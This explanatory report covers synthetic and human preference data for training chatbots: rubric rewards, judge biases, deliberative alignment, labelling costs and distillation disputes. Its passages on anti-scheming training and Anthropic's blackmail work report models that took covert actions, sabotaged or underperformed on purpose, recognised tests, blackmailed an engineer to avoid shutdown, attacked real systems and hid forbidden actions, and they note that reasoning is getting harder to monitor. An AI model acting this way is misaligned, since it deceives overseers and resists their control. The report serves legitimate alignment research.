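For specialised answers, a developer can break the judgement into smaller questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual procedure. Each request has its own list of criteria, and each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A judging model sets $g_k$ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

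$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks about adding ibuprofen. A doctor might give 5 points for mentioning the risk of bleeding, 3 for advising the user to ask a pharmacist, and −4 for recommending a dose. An answer that mentions the risk, leaves out the pharmacist and recommends no dose earns $(5 + 4)/12 = 0.75$. The doctor has already decided which items matter, so the judging model only has to check whether each one is present.

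In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training with rubrics to training with a single overall score from a judging model. The best version of the rubric method improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Rubrics also helped smaller judges and reduced the differences between judges of different sizes. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which benefits if rubrics are widely adopted, but GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so its scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers.

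Grading by rubric costs very little once the rubric exists. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on 402 requests, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, and spent about $12 on judging. That figure excludes the experts' work on the roughly 3,000 criteria. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then fell, so even this small run needed someone to decide when to stop. A check with a second judge was inconclusive because it also used newly generated answers.

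Rubrics are useful even when a program can check the final result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution, which a check of the final number would miss. It also reports that training on both checkable problems and rubric-graded open questions worked better than training on either alone. Another method, QuRL, uses web pages to build a separate rubric for each question, so writing the criteria is also becoming automated.

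The choice of judge matters even when the rubric is fixed. *Judging the Judges* (October 2026) kept the rubric the same and changed only the judging model, and the trained models differed meaningfully. Its method uses several judges during training and treats the spread of their scores as part of the training signal.

### Biases of models and people

A rule of thumb holds that human labels are noisy but unbiased, while model labels are consistent but biased. Noise here means errors that differ from one label to the next, and bias means errors in the same direction. If each label is off by a constant bias $b$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ labels has an expected squared error of

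$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More labels reduce noise but not bias. If human labelers' errors were random and a model judge's errors systematic, a developer could average out the human errors by buying more labels, but extra model labels would only train the chatbot more thoroughly in the judge's bias.

The biases most often attributed to model judges are preferences for answers in a particular position, longer answers and answers from the judge's own model family. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists commonly quoted sizes of 5–15% for position, 10–20% for length and 10–25% for self-preference. Newer measurements differ considerably from these figures.

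Position bias is the easiest to correct. Lee and colleagues found it especially in smaller judges, and removed much of its effect by running every comparison in both orders and averaging, which doubles the number of judgements. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judging models, found an average position bias of only 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5, a cheaper Chinese model.

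The same audit measured a length bias below 0.011 for every judge on MT-Bench. It used one rubric and one way of measuring the bias, and it warns against applying the result elsewhere. An April 2026 paper, also called *Judging the Judges*, did find length biases among five judges. Most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it in 88–100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o were better at telling useful detail from padding, so their apparent length bias was partly a correct judgement of quality.

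Self-preference was just as uneven. In that paper's 50 comparisons of answers from Gemini and Claude, the judges did not consistently favour their own model family. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate bias, but it gives little support for a general figure of 10–25%.

Judges' mistakes on hard questions may be a larger problem than any of these biases. The audit reports agreement as $\kappa$, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, $\kappa$ was 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the two possible verdicts are equally common, the share of correct verdicts is $(1+\kappa)/2$, or about 65%, 80% and 94%. These models are a generation or more old, and the trend suggests that current judges make fewer mistakes.

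The rule holds up less well for human labels. The disagreements among InstructGPT's contractors look like noise, but Anthropic's workers consistently rewarded evasive answers, and extra labels under the same instructions would have repeated that error. People may also favour longer answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, human feedback led to longer answers just as AI feedback did, and on one further dataset neither kind produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers corrected for length. Biases in human labels are also harder to examine than a model's, because nobody can rerun the same workers with the answers in a different order.

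### Sending the hard comparisons to people

If models judge most pairs well and fail on a difficult minority, a developer could send only that minority to people. Suppose a judging model finds four-fifths of pairs easy and is right on 95% of those and 60% of the rest, which makes it right on 88% overall. Suppose also that people are right 84% of the time, the figure implied by the agreement between InstructGPT's contractors. Giving people only the difficult fifth would raise overall accuracy to about 93%, higher than either would reach alone, with a fifth of the human labour.

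This calculation assumes that people do better than the model on the pairs it often misjudges, and that the developer can identify those pairs. The first assumption is doubtful if the pairs are hard for people too. If people also got only 60% of them right, the developer would pay for human labels and gain nothing. If the developer sent people a random selection of pairs, most of the human labels would go to pairs the model had already judged correctly, so simply mixing human and model labels may not help.

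The developer must also be able to tell which pairs are difficult. Bai and colleagues found that a judging model's probabilities for "A" and "B" were a fairly good guide to how often it was right, so a preference near 0.5 could mark a pair for human review. When the model writes out its reasoning first, its verdicts are more accurate, but its final preference is nearly always close to 0 or 1 and no longer shows which pairs are difficult. Developers could instead look for pairs on which several judges disagree, or on which one judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped. Neither method would reveal a bias that all the judges share, so people would also need to review a random sample of the pairs that seem easy.

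### Training a model on the rules themselves

Judges and rubrics can score only the cases a developer gives them, and users will bring others. In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the labels, but the chatbot never trains on their text, so it has to learn the rules from thousands of examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that puts the rules into the training data.

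OpenAI first trained a reasoning model, one that writes out its working before it answers, to be helpful without using any safety data. It then gave the model safety-related requests together with the relevant part of its written policy. The model wrote its reasoning, with references to the policy, and an answer. A second model with access to the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so that it would learn to recall the rules without being shown them. It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using the second model to assign the rewards. No person wrote or labelled any of the reasoning or answers.

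In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter-substitution code to ask how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the rule against helping people evade the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests.

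Attempts to reproduce the method on smaller open models had weaker results. *STAIR* (2025) trained several models on 25,000 safety-related requests with written policies. The models refused plain harmful requests more often but remained vulnerable to disguised ones. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had stronger reasoning models write the training data for smaller student models. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behaviour from before this training, and a larger teacher did not always produce a safer student.

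When a student gave an unsafe answer, it often gave safe ones to the same request on other tries. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers to each request and kept the one whose internal representation was least similar to the original student's. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28–35% on three tests, which supports their view that the unsafe answers came from the original student, whose behaviour the training had not fully replaced.

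Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) tested how far the method carries over to new situations. Apollo and OpenAI trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on rules against deceptive or covert actions, using a narrow set of situations. Apollo then ran 26 evaluations covering other kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and deliberately poor work. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. After further training on tasks such as coding, o4-mini's rate rose to 0.8%.

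The models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. After the training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%, and a separate experiment showed that such reasoning makes covert actions less likely. The increase of 2.2 percentage points can't by itself explain the 12.6-point fall in covert actions, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* gives the same warning and adds that rare but serious failures remained.

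### Anthropic's work on blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined what kind of data makes good behaviour carry over to new situations. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attributed this mainly to the safety training data, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat and was enough for a chatbot but not for a model that reads email and acts on its own.

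In an initial experiment, Claude generated situations much like the tests, and a judging model removed every response in which the AI misbehaved. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining examples only lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was a poor judge of this unfamiliar setting.

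| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | None | 22% |
| Similar situations, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good actions with ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows show the same good behaviour. For the third row, a hidden instruction led Claude to discuss its values as it responded, and the program removed that instruction before training. The rest of the improvement came from changing the situation. In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Although the AI never faced a dilemma itself, this dataset worked as well as one 28 times larger.

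Anthropic then ran a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of behaviour. Training on the small set of advice had improved the audit results, but training on cases like the tests had not. A developer who looked only at the blackmail tests would have seen a near-perfect score in both cases. Kutasov and colleagues call training on cases like the tests risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

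The best data depended on a step that resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI. After Claude wrote a piece of advice, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's principles and rewrote its answer to match. Leaving out this step raised the rate of misbehaviour to 19%, while leaving out the rewriting of the users' questions instead raised it only to 2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the answers.

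In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on ordinary-looking documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs behaving well, all written by models. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement. A related Anthropic paper, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they are first trained on documents about different principles. An example of good behaviour fits many rules, and the documents seem to influence which one the model learns.

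Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the tests. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that work on Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

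The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that better data can improve a model's behaviour in some situations the data does not describe, and that obvious data may fail to. Lindsey writes about models in use, where far more situations arise than any set of tests can cover. Model-written data has reduced the failures that developers knew to measure, often by a factor of ten or more, but it hasn't made behaviour dependable outside what they measured.

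### From labelling examples to writing principles and auditing

As models take over the judging, people spend more of their effort on writing the principles the models apply. Bai and colleagues (2022) chose their 16 principles in what they called an ad hoc way, for research. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), credits two lead authors, several other contributors, "several Claude models" and outside reviewers. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put its length at 20,000 words and discuss its use in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

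Writing 20,000 words takes far fewer hours than labelling 180,000 comparisons, but a careless principle affects every answer that a model rewrites or judges under it, not just one comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* makes a similar point about OpenAI's method, where the question becomes what the written rules should contain. Crowdworkers can't settle that question by working more hours, because they would be following the same rules.

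The other growing task is checking whether the training worked. In the web edition of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic commits to reporting where Claude's behaviour departs from the document. Auditors have so far relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore put more effort into inspecting models' internal activity and investigating particular incidents.

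In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods and data to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in audits and on larger models. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. The agents could measure their progress because each problem already had a public benchmark, unlike blackmail, which had no such test until Anthropic's researchers wrote one.

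## Comparisons of human and model-made data at equal cost

Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback trained a chatbot about as well as human feedback when they used the same number of comparisons from each source. But developers usually have a fixed budget, which buys many more labels from a model than from people, so in practice they choose between a small human dataset and a large synthetic one.

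### The cost of one usable example

Before any data exists, someone has to write guidelines or prompts, try them out and build the tools. Call this fixed cost $F$. Each candidate example then costs $g$ to generate and $k$ to check, and only a share $a$ of the candidates is good enough to keep. If the developer ends up with $N$ usable examples, the cost of each is

$$c = \frac{F}{N} + \frac{g + k}{a}$$

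Suppose set-up takes \$5,000 of an engineer's time, a model writes each candidate for \$0.002 and checks it for \$0.008, and half the candidates pass the check. Each example then costs \$0.52 in a dataset of 10,000, including \$0.50 for set-up, and \$0.025 in a dataset of a million. Published prices per label usually leave out the set-up cost $F$, so they are much more accurate for the large dataset than for the small one.

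### Prices per label from 2023 to 2026

Lee and colleagues estimated the price of a label from public price lists. In 2023, GPT-4 cost \$0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and \$0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. A labelling prompt averaged 830 tokens and the model's reasoning averaged 61. Each comparison ran twice, once with the two summaries in each order, so a label cost about \$0.06. For human labels, they applied Google Cloud's rate of about \$0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words of a post and its two summaries, which comes to \$0.67.

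Model labels soon became much cheaper. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) put GPT-4o's February 2025 price at \$2.50 per million tokens. At that rate, the same labelling job would cost less than half a cent. For school mathematics problems, they spent \$0.0023 on each demonstration and \$0.0011 on each preference label. They cite a 2021 estimate of \$0.50 to \$1.00 for each human-written example.

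Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs \$1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above \$10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than \$0.01. He expects the gap to widen, because human labour costs about the same from year to year while models get better and cheaper.

The price ratio between human and model labels can also depend on how many people check each item. In *HRLAIF* (2024), ranking nine answers to one prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5-turbo and about ¥150 with people, with three people judging every pair. The model's labels were noticeably less accurate on problem-solving than on open questions. A revised procedure increased overall accuracy by 9.75% and brought the price to ¥0.35, so better model labels can cost very little extra.

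| Source | Job | Human price | Model price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | Compare two summaries | \$0.67 | \$0.06 | 11 |
| *HRLAIF*, 2024 | Rank nine answers | About ¥150 | ¥0.32 | About 470 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 2021 and 2025 prices | Write one answer | \$0.50–1.00 | \$0.0023 | 217–435 |
| Lambert, 2026 | Compare two answers | \$1 to over \$10 | Under \$0.01 | Over 100 |

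### A labelling study that priced both sides

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained models on human labels and on model-made labels to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for \$416, or \$0.083 per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for \$28, or about \$0.001 each. The human price is low because the comments are short. In the main round, each worker made about 1,100 judgements in three hours, or one every ten seconds.

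They then trained small classifiers on the labels and scored them with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to hostile and harmless comments. These are the results for one classifier, ModernGBERT:

| Training labels | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | \$316 | 0.726 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | \$4 | 0.760 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | \$28 | 0.771 |

The large GPT-5.2 dataset also won on two of the other three classifiers, while on the fourth, german-bert, human labels scored 0.740 against 0.718.

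The \$316 is somewhat too high because it uses the average price per comment. Three or six people labelled each of the 1,200 test comments, but only one person labelled each training comment. Dividing the total by the roughly 8,150 judgements gives about 5 cents per judgement and \$194 for the training set, which is still seven times the price of the larger GPT-5.2 dataset. The result may not apply to chatbot training data, which is much more complex than yes-or-no labels on short comments.

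### What a fixed budget buys for a chatbot

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data for chatbot training at equal cost. They used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. For each model and task, they spent \$100, \$200, \$300, \$400 or \$1,000 on either human or synthetic preference pairs and trained the model on those pairs. They added a \$13,000 budget for human data because the smaller budgets buy too little of it to train on properly.

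To make a synthetic helpfulness pair, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 a randomly chosen persona and had it write a short conversation with two versions of the last answer. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two versions 32 times in random order, and the version it chose most often counted as better. The human pairs came from existing datasets. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with answers that people had preferred in the original datasets.

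A synthetic pair cost \$0.0102 for helpfulness and \$0.0194 for summarisation. The assumed cost of a human pair was \$1.30, based on an earlier project that had paid crowdworkers at least \$60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. At these prices, \$1,000 buys 769 human helpfulness pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

The first few hundred dollars of synthetic data gave most of the benefit. After that, the win rate on helpfulness levelled off for Llama and Qwen. For Olmo it fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at \$1,000, while the share of answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that data quality limited further gains, since a single small model wrote every example and each additional one probably added less new information.

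HelpSteer3, the best source of human data for helpfulness, hardly improved the models at budgets up to \$1,000. At \$13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. In summarisation, human data remained worse than synthetic data for all three models, even at \$13,000. Llama's best win rate on that task was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data.

A small amount of human data could make a model worse. Qwen won 41% of summarisation comparisons before fine-tuning, 20% after fine-tuning on 230 human pairs, and 52% after 10,000. The first few hundred examples may have damaged the model's existing skill before there were enough to improve it.

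Synthetic data did as well as human data or better at every budget where the two were compared. It is less certain how much more money human data needs to match synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues put it at roughly a hundred times as much for helpfulness, but \$13,000 is only 33 to 65 times the \$200 to \$400 that already gave high win rates with synthetic data. They tested no helpfulness budget between \$1,000 and \$13,000, so human data may match synthetic data at well below \$13,000.

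### How far these results reach

Any assumed price for human data between \$1.00 and \$1.60 leads to the same conclusions, and a price near the top of Lambert's range would make human data look worse.

The judge is a bigger concern, because a model chose the preferred answers in the synthetic data and another model scored the results. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so it is hard to say which verdicts were correct. The judge's instructions for summaries also gave no weight to tone or sounding human, qualities that human data might teach.

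The datasets differ in where their answers came from as well as in who judged them. In most of the human datasets, people compared the answers, but models had usually written them. The summarisation set dates from 2020, so its summaries come from much older models than the 2024 model that wrote the synthetic ones. Part of synthetic data's advantage may come from using a newer model to write the answers. A fairer test would have people and a model judge the same pairs of new answers.

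The human sources also varied greatly in quality. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and training on it made all three models perform worse than they had before training. Comments gain votes for humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and they do not read like a chatbot's answers. Restricting the data to serious forums and clear-cut votes did not solve the problem.

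All the models in the study were small. Using a stronger model to write or judge the examples could improve the best results achievable with synthetic data, and larger base models may respond differently to both kinds of data. The study offers good evidence that a developer with a few hundred dollars and a small model should start with synthetic data, but little evidence about what would work for a company training the strongest model in the world.

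### Why buying some of each did not help

If synthetic data works early and human data works late, a mixture might be expected to give the benefits of both. Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures with a total budget of \$13,000. If a share $\alpha$ of the money goes to human data, the number of synthetic pairs for each human one is about

$$130 \cdot \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Splitting the budget evenly would buy 130 synthetic pairs for every human pair. With 90% of the budget spent on human data, there would still be more than 14 synthetic pairs for every human pair. Human data therefore received between 95% and 99% of the budget.

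In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. With the mixture, Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data. Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from combining the two. Their model trained on both kinds of label won 71% of comparisons against the fine-tuned starting model, and the one trained on human labels alone won 74%. The difference was not statistically significant.

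Neither experiment tested the division of labour with the best case for it, in which people get the examples that a model is likely to get wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest another order, training with AI feedback first and then having people compare the improved model's answers. Human effort would then go to mistakes that the cheap AI feedback had not fixed.

### Checking as the main expense

Writing the synthetic data cost far less than judging it. For helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues generated 214,528 candidate conversations for \$15.56. Simple programs then discarded about half, for reasons such as repetition or unusual length. Judging the rest cost \$1,052.67, or 98.5% of the \$1,068.23 total. Dividing each cost by the number of candidates generated gives $g = \$0.00007$ and $k = \$0.0049$. With 49% of the candidates kept, the formula gives the \$0.0102 per pair.

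The order of the checks saved money, since having Qwen-3-32B judge every candidate would have cost about \$2,130. The researchers could probably have saved far more by asking for fewer verdicts per pair. On average, 91.9% of the 32 verdicts on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, so a single verdict would have changed the label for only about 8% of pairs.

Checks by people change the calculation much more. Suppose people review a share $f$ of the synthetic pairs at the human price $h$, and a synthetic pair without review costs $s$. Synthetic data is then cheaper than human data by a factor of

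$$R = \frac{h}{s + f h}$$

With $h = \$1.30$ and $s = \$0.0102$, the results are:

| Share that people check | Cost per pair | Pairs for \$1,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$0.010 | About 98,000 | 127-fold |
| 1% | \$0.023 | About 43,000 | 56-fold |
| 5% | \$0.075 | About 13,300 | 17-fold |
| 20% | \$0.270 | About 3,700 | 5-fold |
| All | \$1.310 | 763 | None |

When people check 5% of the pairs, their review accounts for 6.5 of the 7.5 cents. Cheaper models could hardly raise $R$, because it can never exceed $1/f$, which is 20 at this review rate. The price of synthetic data then depends almost entirely on the price of human review.

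How much of a dataset people need to check depends on what the check is for. A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. In *HRLAIF*, people checked 500 pairs in each main category, and a sample of that size gives an error rate to within about 4 percentage points. Checking 500 pairs at \$1.30 each costs \$650 however large the dataset is, so this cost belongs in $F$. But reviewing 5% of the pairs corrects mistakes only in that 5%, so a developer who needs every example to be right has to have them all reviewed and saves nothing.

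### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preferences

A developer must also choose what kind of data to buy. Raghavendra and colleagues, from the Georgia Tech group behind the study of fixed budgets, split budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. They trained more than 1,000 models, all under 10 billion parameters, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. In each comparison, both kinds of data came from the same source, either people or a model.

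Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. Above that, the best share of preference data grew with the total number of examples. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations. OpenAI had used close to the 25% split for InstructGPT, with a little over a quarter of the prompts for demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations altogether worked badly, for a reason that lies in the method. Like the study of fixed budgets, this one mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer to instruction $x$, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model it started from, the loss is

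$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The DPO loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model, which is a disadvantage if the starting model is poor. Given a mathematics problem, the base model often replied with a word or phrase, even when the prompt asked for steps. DPO encouraged some step-by-step work but did not teach the model the required format.

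Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first fixed most of this and raised scores on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%. The benefit came more gradually on instruction following, where the base model's style was closer to the target.

These results assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the price of a demonstration from ten times that of a preference pair to a fifth of it. At most of these prices, the best use of the money was still a short round of demonstrations followed by mostly preference pairs. Spending more on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than preference pairs. They cite similar prices for human data, at \$0.50 to \$1.00 for a demonstration and \$0.67 for a preference pair. For professional tasks, writing a demonstration takes hours, which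 strengthens the case for buying only a few. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics data and graded two of the other tasks, so its biases may have influenced the results.

### Costs that the price of a label leaves out

Lee and colleagues say that their prices omit setting up the model's labelling, training human annotators and paying for expertise. The quality of the labels can depend on set-up. When Hakimi and colleagues first asked people a single question about each comment, agreement was only 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then asked two questions instead, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. They later gave GPT-5.2 the same guidelines. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version improved the classifiers by 0.018 to 0.050 over a single question. Work on the human project therefore improved the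 model's cheap labels, but neither price includes the cost of that work.

The formula gives the dataset size at which a synthetic pipeline recovers its set-up cost. If the pipeline needs \$10,000 more engineering than a human project, and its pairs cost \$0.0102 instead of \$1.30, it becomes cheaper after about 7,750 pairs. A developer who wants only a thousand examples, as LIMA recommends, would save money by paying people at \$1.30 per pair. If human pairs cost \$10 each, synthetic data would break even at about 1,000 pairs.

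Trial runs also add to the cost. In the fixed-budget study, the best amount of synthetic data varied by model, so a developer has to train and test several versions to find the right amount. The study's experiments took about 9,650 hours on graphics processors. At an assumed rent of 40 cents an hour, they would cost \$3,860, more than the \$3,193 for both synthetic datasets together. A developer working with one model would need only part of that processor time.

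The classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A company that sends only uncertain cases to its moderators would therefore catch fewer errors with the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels. People also had to label the test set, which was needed to check whether the cheap labels worked.

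### Who pays for the teacher

The model that writes the data also costs money to build. Banerjee and colleagues priced theirs at \$0.05 per million input tokens and \$0.08 per million output tokens, the going rate for running a model of that size. That rate covers little of the cost of creating the model, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained on a large set of instruction examples, starting from a base model that Meta had paid for.

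The cost of model-written data depends heavily on how many users share the expense of training the model. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million processor-hours to train the base model behind R1. At an assumed \$2 an hour, that is roughly \$5.6 million before any salaries or failed runs. If someone built such a model only to write 105,000 preference pairs, each pair would cost about \$53, far more than a crowdworker charges. If the model already exists and serves millions of customers, the extra cost of using it as a teacher is close to the price of running it. Synthetic data is cheap because the teacher has already been built for other uses, so its price depends on someone else having a motive to build good teachers.

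Lambert describes large developers that train a large model mainly for internal use, then use its outputs to improve their other models. This spreads the cost of the large "teacher" model across many products. A smaller developer has to find a teacher model it can use for only the cost of running it, and the owners of the best ones restrict this use.

### Bans on training rivals

Databricks turned to its own employees because OpenAI bans the use of its models' outputs to build rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its own terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the three companies, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude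 models*, Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the complaint in a joint advisory (2026). They named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, saying it gives them much shorter development times and lower training costs.

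The price gap is a clear motive for using model-made data. If exchanges with a model cost one cent each, 16 million would cost \$160,000, while the same number of human answers at \$1 each would cost \$16 million. Long reasoning or coding exchanges cost more than a cent, but human work on such tasks also costs more.

Critics of the complaints can point out that nobody objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Lambert describes training small open models on the outputs of closed commercial ones as common practice. The accused companies therefore differ from much academic research in permission, scale and the use of false accounts. A ban also protects the company that wrote it, which may keep distilling its own teacher model while its rivals pay people or use a weaker teacher.

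It is also unclear how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector, because the disclosures do not measure it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). A count of exchanges shows how often someone used a model, but not how much of another model's ability came from its answers. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

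A ban on copying the best models may not raise the cost of ordinary chatbot data by much. All the synthetic pairs in the fixed-budget study came from models that anyone can download, and they cost about a cent each. The ban matters more for tasks where only the strongest models give good answers, because the quality of the teacher model limits what cheap data can achieve.

Copying answers may also transfer ability more reliably than safety. Anthropic argues that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits Pathmanathan and Huang's finding that student models kept some unsafe behaviour even when stronger models wrote their safety training data. A developer who gets a capable model cheaply this way may still have to pay separately for its alignment.

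## Experiments on the faults of model-written data

At a cent per example, a developer can afford far more model-written data than anyone will read. Experiments have found that training on such data can teach a model to sound convincing without making it more capable, and can narrow the range of its answers. The data can also pass on the mistakes of the model that wrote it, as well as traits that no reader could find in the text.

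### Style without ability

In early 2023, several groups announced small open models that seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT in preference tests like Alpaca's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked this by building their own imitators. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT answers that people had already published, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitators' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

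Tests with right answers gave a different picture. Natural Questions asks for facts that appear in Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

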